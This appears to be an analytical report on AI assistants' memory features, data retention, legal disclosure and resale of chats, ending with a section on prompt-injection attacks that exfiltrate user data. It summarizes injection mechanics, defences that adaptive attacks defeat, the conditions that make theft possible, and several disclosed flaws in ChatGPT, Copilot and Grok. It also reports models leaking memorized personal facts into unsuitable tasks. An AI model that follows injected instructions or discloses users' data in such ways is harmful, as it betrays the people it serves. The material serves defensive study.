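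Nine of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 participants wanted chatbots to recognize conversations about mental health and offer privacy prompts or temporary chats. Anvari and Wehbe (2025) designed such a prompt in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*. Software on the user's device would check each message and, if it found personal details, display the question "Would you like to rephrase or continue?" The question would appear before the message left the device, so it could prevent disclosure. Anvari and Wehbe have planned a trial but have not reported results, so it is unknown whether people would rephrase or just click "continue."

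Too many warnings would probably defeat their purpose. A warning triggered by the detector in *Trust No Bot* would have interrupted most of the queries, often over a fictional character's name, and would have missed a question about taking small doses of cannabis. Wang and colleagues suggest using such cues selectively, so as not to disrupt a supportive conversation. They also propose a summary at the end of a chat that separates what the user said from what a model could infer. The user would probably learn something new from that summary, but not from a reminder that health is a sensitive subject.

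In the booking, the agent has little reason to warn the user about her passport number or her epilepsy. If she asks it to tell the airline about her condition, it can mention once that the airline may want a doctor's letter, and then do as she asks. The agent should warn her about the password at once. If she says she knows the risk and wants the agent to use the password anyway, it can still direct her to the secure form, where paying for the tickets takes her only a few seconds of typing.

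## What do assistants remember, and what do they already refuse to remember?

Once the agent has booked the flights, it no longer needs anything the user told it. It may still keep a note of her epilepsy, depending on the provider's memory feature and on settings she may never have opened. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, computer scientists who audited memory features in 2026, list seven assistants with memory, and only Mistral's has it off by default. Anthropic publishes unusually specific rules about what its assistant, Claude, may not save, and these rules show how declining to store data works in practice.

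### How memory works

Talking to an assistant almost never changes the underlying model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish what a model learned in training from what it has in its context and what the application keeps for later. Memory features use the last two by loading saved text into the context. The provider can typically search, correct and delete that saved text, which is much harder to do with anything the model learned in training.

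Some products save short notes, such as "User is vegetarian". Others condense many chats into a summary and revise it as new chats arrive. A product can also keep old chats unchanged and search them when they seem relevant. Such a search often compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it can connect a request for dinner ideas with an old remark about gluten even though the two share no words.

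An assistant with memory can save mistakes as well as facts. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user who can't eat gluten asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. That error would affect one answer in an ordinary chat, but it could affect every later recommendation if the system saves it. Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected.

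### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it wrote mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process called dreaming in April 2025, which draws on past chats without waiting for a request. In June 2026, it began to roll out a version that builds ChatGPT's memory mainly through dreaming. This version also updates old memories, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip.

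OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. None of these criteria covers whether it leaves out facts the user would rather it forgot.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and ChatGPT can use it to refine web searches, for example by applying a dietary preference when searching for restaurants. A remembered fact can therefore reach outsiders through a search as well as through a connected app.

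Claude stores its memory in short files sorted by topic and adds to them during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks, also uses this memory when it runs in the cloud. Users on paid plans can separately ask Claude to search their old chats.

Gemini draws "personalised insights" from past chats and keeps instructions that users ask it to save, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google relies on consent for the memory feature for users covered by European or British data protection law.

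| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | A summary drawn from past chats, and saved notes | Topic files | Insights from past chats, and saved instructions |
| What the user can review | A summary that may omit details | A list of topic files | A summary |
| Sensitive facts she shares | Can appear in memory | Stay out unless she switches them on | Gemini may use them to personalize replies |
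| Memory after she deletes a chat | A separate saved note can remain | Notes made from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize replies |
| Chats that create no memories | Temporary | Incognito | Temporary |

A user who reviews her memory page may not see everything the assistant remembers about her, and she can't correct or delete a note she doesn't know about. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users, gave them personal attributes from a list of 83, and had each chat with the assistants. They then compared the memory pages with what the assistants revealed when questioned, and found that the pages showed about 20% less on average. Part of this gap is by design, since OpenAI describes its summary as incomplete.

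### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories instead of invented ones, using ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under the GDPR and donated for research. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in the United States or Europe, and nearly three-quarters were men.

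ChatGPT's note-taking tool left a record in each history, so the researchers could match every note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 of these notes, or memories, in the histories of 65 of the 80 people.

The researchers detected no request to save anything for 96% of these memories. They searched the users' messages for trigger words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found them in only 84 cases. They may have missed some requests, because the trigger words they list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But they would have to have missed hundreds to change the overall finding.

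The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every memory using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of them and special-category data in 7%. The shares of people affected were much higher because people had many memories each. Of those with memories, 54% had at least one containing special-category data, and 35% had at least one about their health.

These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the English memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. The model's errors matter most for the rarer category. If it wrongly flagged one harmless note in 20, those errors would make up most of the 7%. The 28% may be too low, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably includes a note in someone's account that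 he likes the band Nirvana.

The findings fit poorly with OpenAI's stated policy. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for a year-end feature, states that ChatGPT is trained not to "proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7 per cent) contained special-category data. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned such data, about 60 of these memories would have been saved without a detected request. Labelling errors or missed requests may explain some of them, but probably not all. OpenAI probably trained the model as it describes, but without reliable results.

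OpenAI's current memory page is closer to what the researchers found. It warns that memory can include sensitive information that the user shares, and suggests a temporary chat for anyone who wants to avoid that. This leaves the user responsible for declining, and she has to anticipate the problem before typing.

Relying on explicit requests has another weakness, because the word "remember" may appear in text the user didn't write. Jarin and colleagues had their invented users paste in text containing such cues, as a forwarded email might, and then ask for help with an ordinary task. Copilot stored 25% more attributes than in chats without the cues, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more.

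Dash and colleagues also found what they call psychological information in 52% of the memories. This information was mostly less intimate than the term suggests, since the most common type was "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. But one note recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Such a note could embarrass someone as much as a diagnosis, and it may fall outside the legal list of special categories.

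Most memories were faithful to what people had written. On average, 84% of a memory's words appeared somewhere in the user's history, although this is a lenient test because common words match easily. In a stricter check, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as direct statements or close paraphrases of what users had written, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. The Nirvana note was weakly supported because the user had only asked for similar bands.

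The researchers also built a tool that rewrites a message to reveal less about the person. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a trial on about 36 messages, human reviewers found that roughly nine in ten rewritten messages still produced a useful answer. The tool would suit someone who wants general advice, but not the user in the booking example, who wants a trip planned around her own condition.

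The study covers ChatGPT before the June 2026 redesign, so its percentages may no longer hold. But the share of memories that users didn't ask for has probably not fallen, because OpenAI designed the new system to rely less on explicit requests.

### Anthropic's three levels of storage

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced rules that sort what users say into three levels. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* sets them out:

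- **Ordinary facts.** Claude saves these by default on consumer plans. They include the user's projects, her preferences and the people in her life.
- **Sensitive topics.** Claude does not save these unless the user switches them on. They include health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity.
- **Excluded items.** Claude does not save these even if the user asks. They include government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and Anthropic's help page adds financial account numbers.

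The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user switch sensitive topics on. Once they are on, Claude notifies her each time it saves a sensitive item. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, and on those Claude doesn't save the sensitive item. Switching the setting on doesn't add anything from earlier chats, and switching it off removes the sensitive items already in memory.

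Claude can still use this data even though it declines to store it. For example, it can discuss the user's epilepsy and plan a trip around it. In the booking example, it would save neither her epilepsy nor her passport number by default, and she could change that setting only for her epilepsy. Anthropic's lists do not mention passwords, but the lists may be incomplete, because the company introduces them with "includes".

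The rules are less clear about her brother. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics refers to "your health", while its list of ordinary facts includes the people in the user's life. Claude would probably treat his HIV medication as a sensitive topic. But if the user switches sensitive topics on so that Claude remembers her own condition, nothing in the published rules stops Claude from remembering his too. Her consent would then decide what happens to his data, which would conflict with both the GDPR and contextual integrity.

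### What justifies each level

The main reason to save ordinary facts by default is convenience. If Claude remembers who a user's manager is and how the manager likes updates, the user doesn't have to explain it each time, and a leak would rarely do serious harm. The default still conflicts with data minimization, because Claude saves these facts before any later task needs them. Harmless notes can also combine to reveal something sensitive. A preference for daytime flights, a regular Tuesday appointment and a decision to give up driving might together suggest epilepsy.

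Anthropic lets users choose whether Claude remembers sensitive topics because people differ. Someone with a gluten allergy may want Claude to consider it in every recipe, while someone else may not want any record of their health. Keeping the setting off by default protects people who never think about it, and the others can quickly turn it on. This also fits Feinberg's soft paternalism, since the user has the final say. An active choice is also closer than silence to the explicit consent that the GDPR requires for health data.

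The choice is crude, however, because one switch covers every sensitive topic. A user who wants Claude to remember an allergy must also let it save notes about her religion and politics, then delete any she doesn't want. Separate switches would let users consent more closely to the uses they have in mind, but would make the settings page longer.

The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* raises two further objections. The first is that Claude now saves during the chat, whereas it used to summarize a conversation after it ended, which gave the user a moment to decide that it was not worth keeping. The second, from David Gewirtz of the technology site ZDNET, is that someone seeking help with a personal struggle may not be reassured by a notice every time the subject comes up. But the notices show the user what Claude is saving while she can still easily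 remove it.

Excluding these items looks like hard paternalism. If a competent adult who understands the risk asks Claude to save her passport number, it won't, and Anthropic's stated reason is to protect users' safety and privacy. But the restriction is narrow, because she can still use the number in the conversation and keep a copy in a password manager.

Anthropic could also defend the exclusions as a way to protect other users. A store of identity numbers from millions of people would attract thieves, and a theft would harm users who never asked Claude to save anything. That argument works well for identity and account numbers, which can enable fraud and take seconds to retype.

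It works less well for criminal history and immigration status. Someone who spends months preparing an asylum claim needs advice that takes her status into account in almost every conversation, and explaining it again each time could be tiring and distressing. But she may also have the most to lose if the authorities obtained the note. An informed adult could reasonably choose to save it or not, so this part of the list is the most paternalistic. Anthropic could instead let her save the fact for a few weeks, after a clear warning.

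The exclusions also protect her less than they seem to, because they apply only to memory. If she mentions her immigration status in an ordinary chat, the chat stays in her history, and Claude can find it there if she has a paid plan and asks it to search. She would need an incognito chat to keep it out of both memory and history.

According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini does not save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of its terms of service. This rule targets misuse of the product, so a user who lawfully shares a diagnosis would not trigger it.

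### What deletion removes

Suppose that in November the user wants ChatGPT to forget her epilepsy. She has to delete both the memory and the March chat in which she mentioned the epilepsy, since deleting one may leave the other. She also has to find and delete any other chats, including archived ones, and any uploaded files that mention it. If her Gmail account is connected and contains a letter from her neurologist, she has to disconnect the account or delete the letter.

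OpenAI warns that these changes take time to spread through its systems, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Switching memory off also leaves the old chats in place, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she switches it back on.

Until a change in 2026, deleting a conversation with Claude also removed it from Claude's memory. Now the notes Claude made from the conversation stay until the user deletes them separately or resets memory, which permanently deletes every note. Someone who learned the old behaviour could easily delete a chat and assume that the notes had gone too.

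Deleting a Gemini chat stops Gemini from using it to personalize replies. By default, Google deletes chats after 18 months, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. But if a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Google disconnects these copies from the user's account before sending them to its service providers, but this offers limited protection if the text itself names her and her brother.

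Deletion may also fail in ways the companies don't describe. Jarin and colleagues deleted everything from their test accounts and questioned the assistants again. The assistants revealed much less, but all five still disclosed some attributes, including ones related to health and self-harm. The researchers had used unusual values so they could tell a memory from a lucky guess. They tested Claude before Anthropic's August changes, so Claude may behave differently now.

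### Memories in the wrong setting

An assistant can do harm by mentioning a stored fact to the wrong person, even if no one has stolen the data and no deletion has failed. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which examines how disabled people reason about such disclosures, describes this as a temporal version of the problem that contextual integrity addresses.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 10 fictional people, who have an average of 147 personal attributes each. Every model received each person's full list as its memory, then wrote messages for about 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical check-up. One of the people, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension and earns $72,000 a year. His doctor should learn about the hypertension but not the income, and his financial adviser should learn the reverse.

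The researchers had GPT-5 label each combination of attribute and task as appropriate or not, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy. They kept only the combinations that got the same label from all three viewpoints. Another model then checked which attributes each message revealed.

| Model | Attributes revealed in at least one wrong setting | Necessary attributes shared |
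|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column counts an attribute if GPT-5 revealed it even once, in any unsuitable task, over five attempts at each, so it does not mean that a quarter of the model's messages leaked something. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. The model leaked different facts in response to identical instructions, so a user could not predict the next result from one good one.

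GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more than half of the information its messages needed. Telling models to respect privacy did not solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing. They were fairly good at recognizing that a financial adviser needs financial facts, but much worse at identifying which ones.

The test probably overstates the risk in some products, because it loads every memory into the context, while a product may retrieve only a few. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, since it was used to produce the labels. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

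Later studies suggest that both memory and training can make the problem worse. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), office assistants and tool-using agents committed more violations with memory than without it, and the rate rose as memories accumulated, even though nobody was attacking them. Changing the order of the memories made no difference, so the cause was their accumulated content. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at protecting privacy. In one example, a model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

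Training can also help. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model on CIMemories, where it had wrongly revealed about 26% of attributes after 48 tasks. With training designed to teach it what information suits each setting, the figure stayed below 5%. Other researchers are changing how memory is organized. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that earlier work gave models one flat list of facts, and examines grouping them by area of life instead.

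However, checking for leaked words will not catch every leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to judge from a model's output whether a particular memory had been in its context, and concluded that a model can leak memories without repeating them. For instance, an itinerary that avoids every overnight flight might hint at a medical reason. Leaving a fact out of memory prevents such leaks in later conversations, but telling the model not to mention it might not.

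### One month or three years

Simple arithmetic shows how storage changes the risk. Suppose that each month there is a 0.2% chance (an invented figure) that a stored note about the user's epilepsy reaches someone who shouldn't have it, whether through a misdirected email, a theft, a court order or the sale of the company. Suppose also that each month is independent of the others.

If the monthly chance of exposure is p, the chance of at least one exposure in n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a monthly chance of 0.2%, the chance is about 0.6% over 3 months and 3.5% over 18, the intermediate periods that Google offers, and about 7% over 36. Among 100,000 such users, roughly 200 would have an exposure in the first month and about 7,000 would have at least one over three years.

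Mireshghallah and colleagues use the same formula for repeated attempts at a task. The risk can therefore grow with frequent use as well as with time, because each conversation that loads the note is another chance for the model to mention it in the wrong place.

Real risks are less regular. A single breach could expose everyone's notes at once, and a company's security may improve or decline. The calculation also assumes that no other copy survives. If the provider deletes the note after a month but keeps the original chat for three years, the user still faces whatever risk the chat carries.

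Even so, given this arithmetic, an agent should decide separately whether to use a fact and whether to store it. Using the epilepsy to choose a daytime flight gives the user the full benefit for that booking and adds little risk, because the provider already has her message. Storing the note doesn't improve that booking, creates nearly all of the 7% risk, and saves her only a sentence of typing on each later trip. She might reasonably accept that if she flies every week, but if she flies once in three years, she would get almost nothing in return.

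## Who else can lawfully obtain the data later?

A court order or the sale of a company can expose a user's data without any theft or mistake. The provider can also use old chats for new purposes, such as training models or choosing advertisements. Each of these has affected users since 2025.

Suppose the user booked her flights in March 2026 with a free ChatGPT account and never deleted the chat. It still contains her passport number and bank password, along with references to her epilepsy and her brother's medication.

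### Training

According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all say they use conversations for training, and users can delete chats or change their settings. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic's notice on how it trains Claude lists three kinds of user chat: chats from users who have opted in, chats submitted as feedback, and chats flagged for breaking its usage policy. Someone who never opted in can therefore still contribute a chat by sending feedback on it.

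A company can delete a chat more easily than it can remove the chat's influence on a model. Anthropic may reuse training material for later models, and it warns that it may be unable to correct a model's errors about a person. A model probably won't reproduce one traveller's remark about epilepsy. But Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders know very little about what companies remove from chats before training on them.

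Of the five forms of declining, only discouraging the disclosure could have kept these facts out of the training data. The opt-out setting covers more, because it applies to everything the user types from then on, but her brother has to rely on her to use it.

### Advertising

OpenAI changed its advertising rules soon after the booking, and ConductAtlas, a service that logs changes to companies' published terms, recorded the changes. In March, OpenAI's privacy policy still ruled out targeted advertising. On May 1, ConductAtlas logged a version that lets OpenAI share limited personal data with marketing partners for targeted advertising on other companies' sites, though users can opt out. In June, OpenAI stated that it personalizes ads for users of its Free and Go plans and that they can control this in their settings. By September, OpenAI had added those users' ad history and interests to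 the data it collects.

A user who read the policy before booking would have learned that OpenAI did no targeted advertising, but that changed while her chat was still in her account. Her epilepsy may never influence an ad. In early May, OpenAI also added that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but it can revise that policy too.

If the ad system draws on memory, an agent that saved no note about her epilepsy would give that system less information about her. The chat itself would remain, so switching off ad personalization is the more direct remedy.

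### An order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with an exception for legal reasons. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" because of a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news organizations. According to CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely*, the publishers argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to access paywalled articles.

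The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and developers using OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it did not affect developers with zero-data-retention agreements because OpenAI had never stored their data.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments and laws such as the GDPR. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its arguments and, Dataconomy reported, emphasized that OpenAI's own terms allow it to preserve data to meet legal requirements. The users whose chats the order covered were not parties to the case.

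The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty as of September 26, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was keeping this data, which dated from April to September, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. So if a woman in Ohio deleted a chat about her diagnosis in June 2025, OpenAI probably still had it months after the 30 days ran out.

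The publishers also wanted to read chats, and in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million older ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and email addresses protects people less when their conversations describe their illness, job and family.

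An agent could have reduced this exposure only by discouraging the user from typing the data or, for the bank password, by getting her to change it afterwards.

### Chats as evidence against the user

People also lose control of their chats in their own legal cases. In August 2026, Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* quoted a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private conversations with chatbots had become public in court. Police and opponents in a civil suit can seek such chats. If the user in the booking example later had a car accident, the other driver's lawyers might well want the message where she mentioned her seizures.

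Attorney-client privilege usually keeps a person's conversations with their lawyer out of evidence, but Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that it did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner had used Claude to work on his case after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Neither the judge nor the parties knew of an earlier ruling on the question.

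Heppner's lawyers argued that he had entered information he learned from them into Claude, that he was preparing to talk to them, and that he later gave them the documents. They conceded they had not told him to use Claude. To be privileged, a communication must be between client and lawyer, confidential, and for the purpose of legal advice. Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* reads the decision as finding that at least two of these elements were missing, and probably all three. Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

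Other lawyers read the ruling narrowly. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary privilege rules and did not hold that using AI automatically forfeits protection. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that a client might have a stronger claim to protection if they used an assistant on a lawyer's instructions, or used a business product with confidentiality terms. It also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a contrasting decision that protected work product prepared with AI.

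The agent could have told Heppner at the start that the chat might not be privileged and that he should ask his lawyers before going on. No form of declining the data would have suited his situation well. He wanted help with his defence, and an agent that disregarded the facts would have been useless to him. Deleting Anthropic's log would not have helped either, since the FBI found the documents in his home.

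### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and sought to sell substantially all of its assets.

Character.AI's users had received conflicting messages about their privacy. When consumer groups tested a "therapist" chatbot, it promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). In its privacy policy, the company said that it did not sell personal information for money, but that it could transfer users' data if the company was sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". It also noted that the company had updated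 the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

In November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder had been a company for one day. The signed contract called for a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's privacy assurances to the buyer lapsed at closing, and that the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period after the sale.

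The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' data. The data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given some users. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests and could have resold the data. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. States made a similar argument in 2025, when they told the court handling 23andMe's bankruptcy that selling customers' genetic data required explicit consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States’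 Challenge* (2025).

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

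The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But it excludes only the accounts of people who are minors now, while the attorneys general objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors. The transfer may still include what someone confided in a character at 16 if they have since turned 18, as well as the chats of a child who gave a false age.

The buyer also gets the AI models, which Character.AI trained on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting children's chats would not remove what the models learned from them. He points to a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built on data collected from young children.

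A character that refused to hear anything personal would have defeated the purpose of the service for many users. Leaving facts out of its memory would have done little to protect them, because the chat histories themselves are being transferred. The "therapist" character could at least have avoided promising secrecy.

### A new purpose or a new holder

In each case, the user gave data to one company for one purpose. When the data is used for training or advertising, the same company uses it for a different purpose. In a sale, a different company gets the data, though it may use it for the same purpose at first. A court order to produce chats gives them to someone else for a different purpose.

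These changes can also combine. Mondaq describes Kentucky's allegation that Character.AI "retroactively" repurposed data it already held to tune its model, before any sale. Smalley reports that Google offered $10 million for employee data from Spirit Airlines, another bankrupt company, to train its models. The employees presumably gave the airline their details so that it could employ and pay them.

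Even where the law restricts using data for new purposes, as in Europe, the user has to notice a change before she can respond to it. She could delete her chats when an advertising policy changes, but deletion did not work under the 2025 order. Character.AI's transfer clause is not unusual. Anthropic's notice on training also provides for disclosing personal data in a merger or bankruptcy.

### Is this the agent's problem?

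One could reply that providers and lawmakers are to blame for this and should fix it. A user who wants flights that suit her epilepsy shouldn't get a worse trip because a company might go bankrupt in three years. Lawmakers could require fresh consent before a company sells chats or uses them for advertising. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Smalley that a sale should at least require customers to opt in.

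The record mostly supports this reply, because it includes protections that an agent's discretion could not have achieved. The agreement that ended the preservation order spared European users' chats, and zero-data-retention contracts kept some developers' data out of the order altogether. Character.AI excluded minors' accounts after the states objected.

But outside protection tends to come late. The official appointed to advise the Character.AI court on users' privacy started on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction, when the company had already held the chats for years. Lawmakers also should not remove all access, because courts need evidence, and a rule that put every chatbot conversation beyond their reach would protect fraudsters as well as patients. The surest protection against a legitimate court order is for the data not to exist, which depends mainly on how soon the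 provider deletes it.

The reply also does not account for copies that the agent itself makes. A memory note reading "User has epilepsy" is easier for a buyer or an opposing lawyer to find and use than a remark halfway through a long chat about flights. If the agent also typed the user's condition into a hotel's form, the hotel has a copy that a court can order it to produce, or that it can sell along with the business. Better laws would make these copies less dangerous, but the agent can avoid making them now, with almost no effect on the booking.

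The agent is also responsible for what it tells the user about secrecy. If the frightened user asks whether anyone else will learn about her brother's illness, the agent should tell her that the company keeps the chat and that a court could order its release. She can then leave out his name or tell a friend instead.

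## Can an attacker make the agent hand the data over?

Researchers have repeatedly used prompt injection to make leading assistants send private data to outsiders. In this attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call the resulting unauthorized transfer "exfiltration". The attacker only needs a way to put text in front of the agent, not a court order or access to the provider's servers.

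### One stream of text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an agent's prompt combines the user's task with the emails and web pages the agent reads. Strangers may have written some of these. Developers can mark outside text so that the model treats it as data, a defence called spotlighting. But attackers who adapted their methods to each defence have beaten twelve recent ones, including spotlighting.

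In the booking example, the agent reads the user's message and then compares hotels. If one hotel's page contains a hidden request for the guests' details, that request enters the same context as the user's message.

Ordering a model to keep a secret may not help much. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents explicitly told to protect a confidential value. Attacks that made the injected instruction look like part of the task succeeded 31.9% of the time. Without the order to keep the secret, the figure rose only to 38.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the attack worked because the model mistook the attacker's instruction for part of its job, not because it overcame the model's commitment to secrecy.

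More capable models generally resisted better. Across ten kinds of injection, attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against a small Llama model, 10% against GPT-4o mini and never against GPT-4o. These rates depend on the wordings the researchers chose, and a real attacker can try others, so the zero doesn't show that GPT-4o is immune. Prompt injection has also succeeded against products that run on newer models than GPT-4o.

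### Three conditions for theft

*The Framing Gap* lists three conditions that together make theft possible: the agent has private data in its context, it can read untrusted content, and it has tools that act on the outside world. If any one is missing, an injection cannot carry the user's data to an attacker. For instance, an agent without those tools might still write a misleading answer, but it could not send the data out.

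The booking agent has all three. It holds the user's four items, it reads pages that hotels and advertisers wrote, and it sends forms and web requests.

Designers can easily overlook a channel through which data can leak. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison discusses an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The emails went only to the user, but when she opened a compromised one, images in it could contact an outside site and leak data. Willison calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

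### The disclosed cases

Schwartzman (2024) showed in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* that an attacker could learn a ChatGPT user's age if the user pasted in text that contained hidden instructions. The user didn't have to state her age, because ChatGPT could work it out from a remark about graduating from school that day. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme classed his report as not applicable.

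Later reports describe wider access. *HackedGPT* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes seven flaws and attack techniques. *ZombieAgent*, by Radware, another security company, describes four kinds of attack on ChatGPT. Varonis, a data security company, found several flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, including the one in *CoSnitch* (2026). Adversa AI (2026), a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported the attack on Grok, xAI's assistant.

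| Disclosed | Product | Data within reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (seven flaws) | ChatGPT | Memories and chat history | OpenAI fixed some of them |
| January 2026 (ZombieAgent) | ChatGPT | Connected mail and files, chat history, memories | OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 2025, after a report on September 26 |
| June 2026 (SearchLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Emails, calendar entries, indexed files | Microsoft fixed it |
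| August 2026 (CoSnitch) | Copilot Personal | Connected mail, calendar and files, chat history, memories | Microsoft patched it on August 18, after a report in December 2025 |
| August 2026 | Grok | Name, location, subscription plan, chat history | xAI acknowledged the report of June 3; the attack still worked on August 19 |

Press accounts have confused the two Copilot cases. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places the August flaw in the enterprise product, but Varonis names the consumer version, Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) states that this chain of flaws did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The enterprise product had a separate problem in June. The Next Web reported that one click on a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed a user's mail.

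Vendors and researchers also disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft rated it medium, with a score of 6.5, partly because the victim had to click a link. Requiring a click offers only modest protection, since people click links routinely and this one led to a real Microsoft site.

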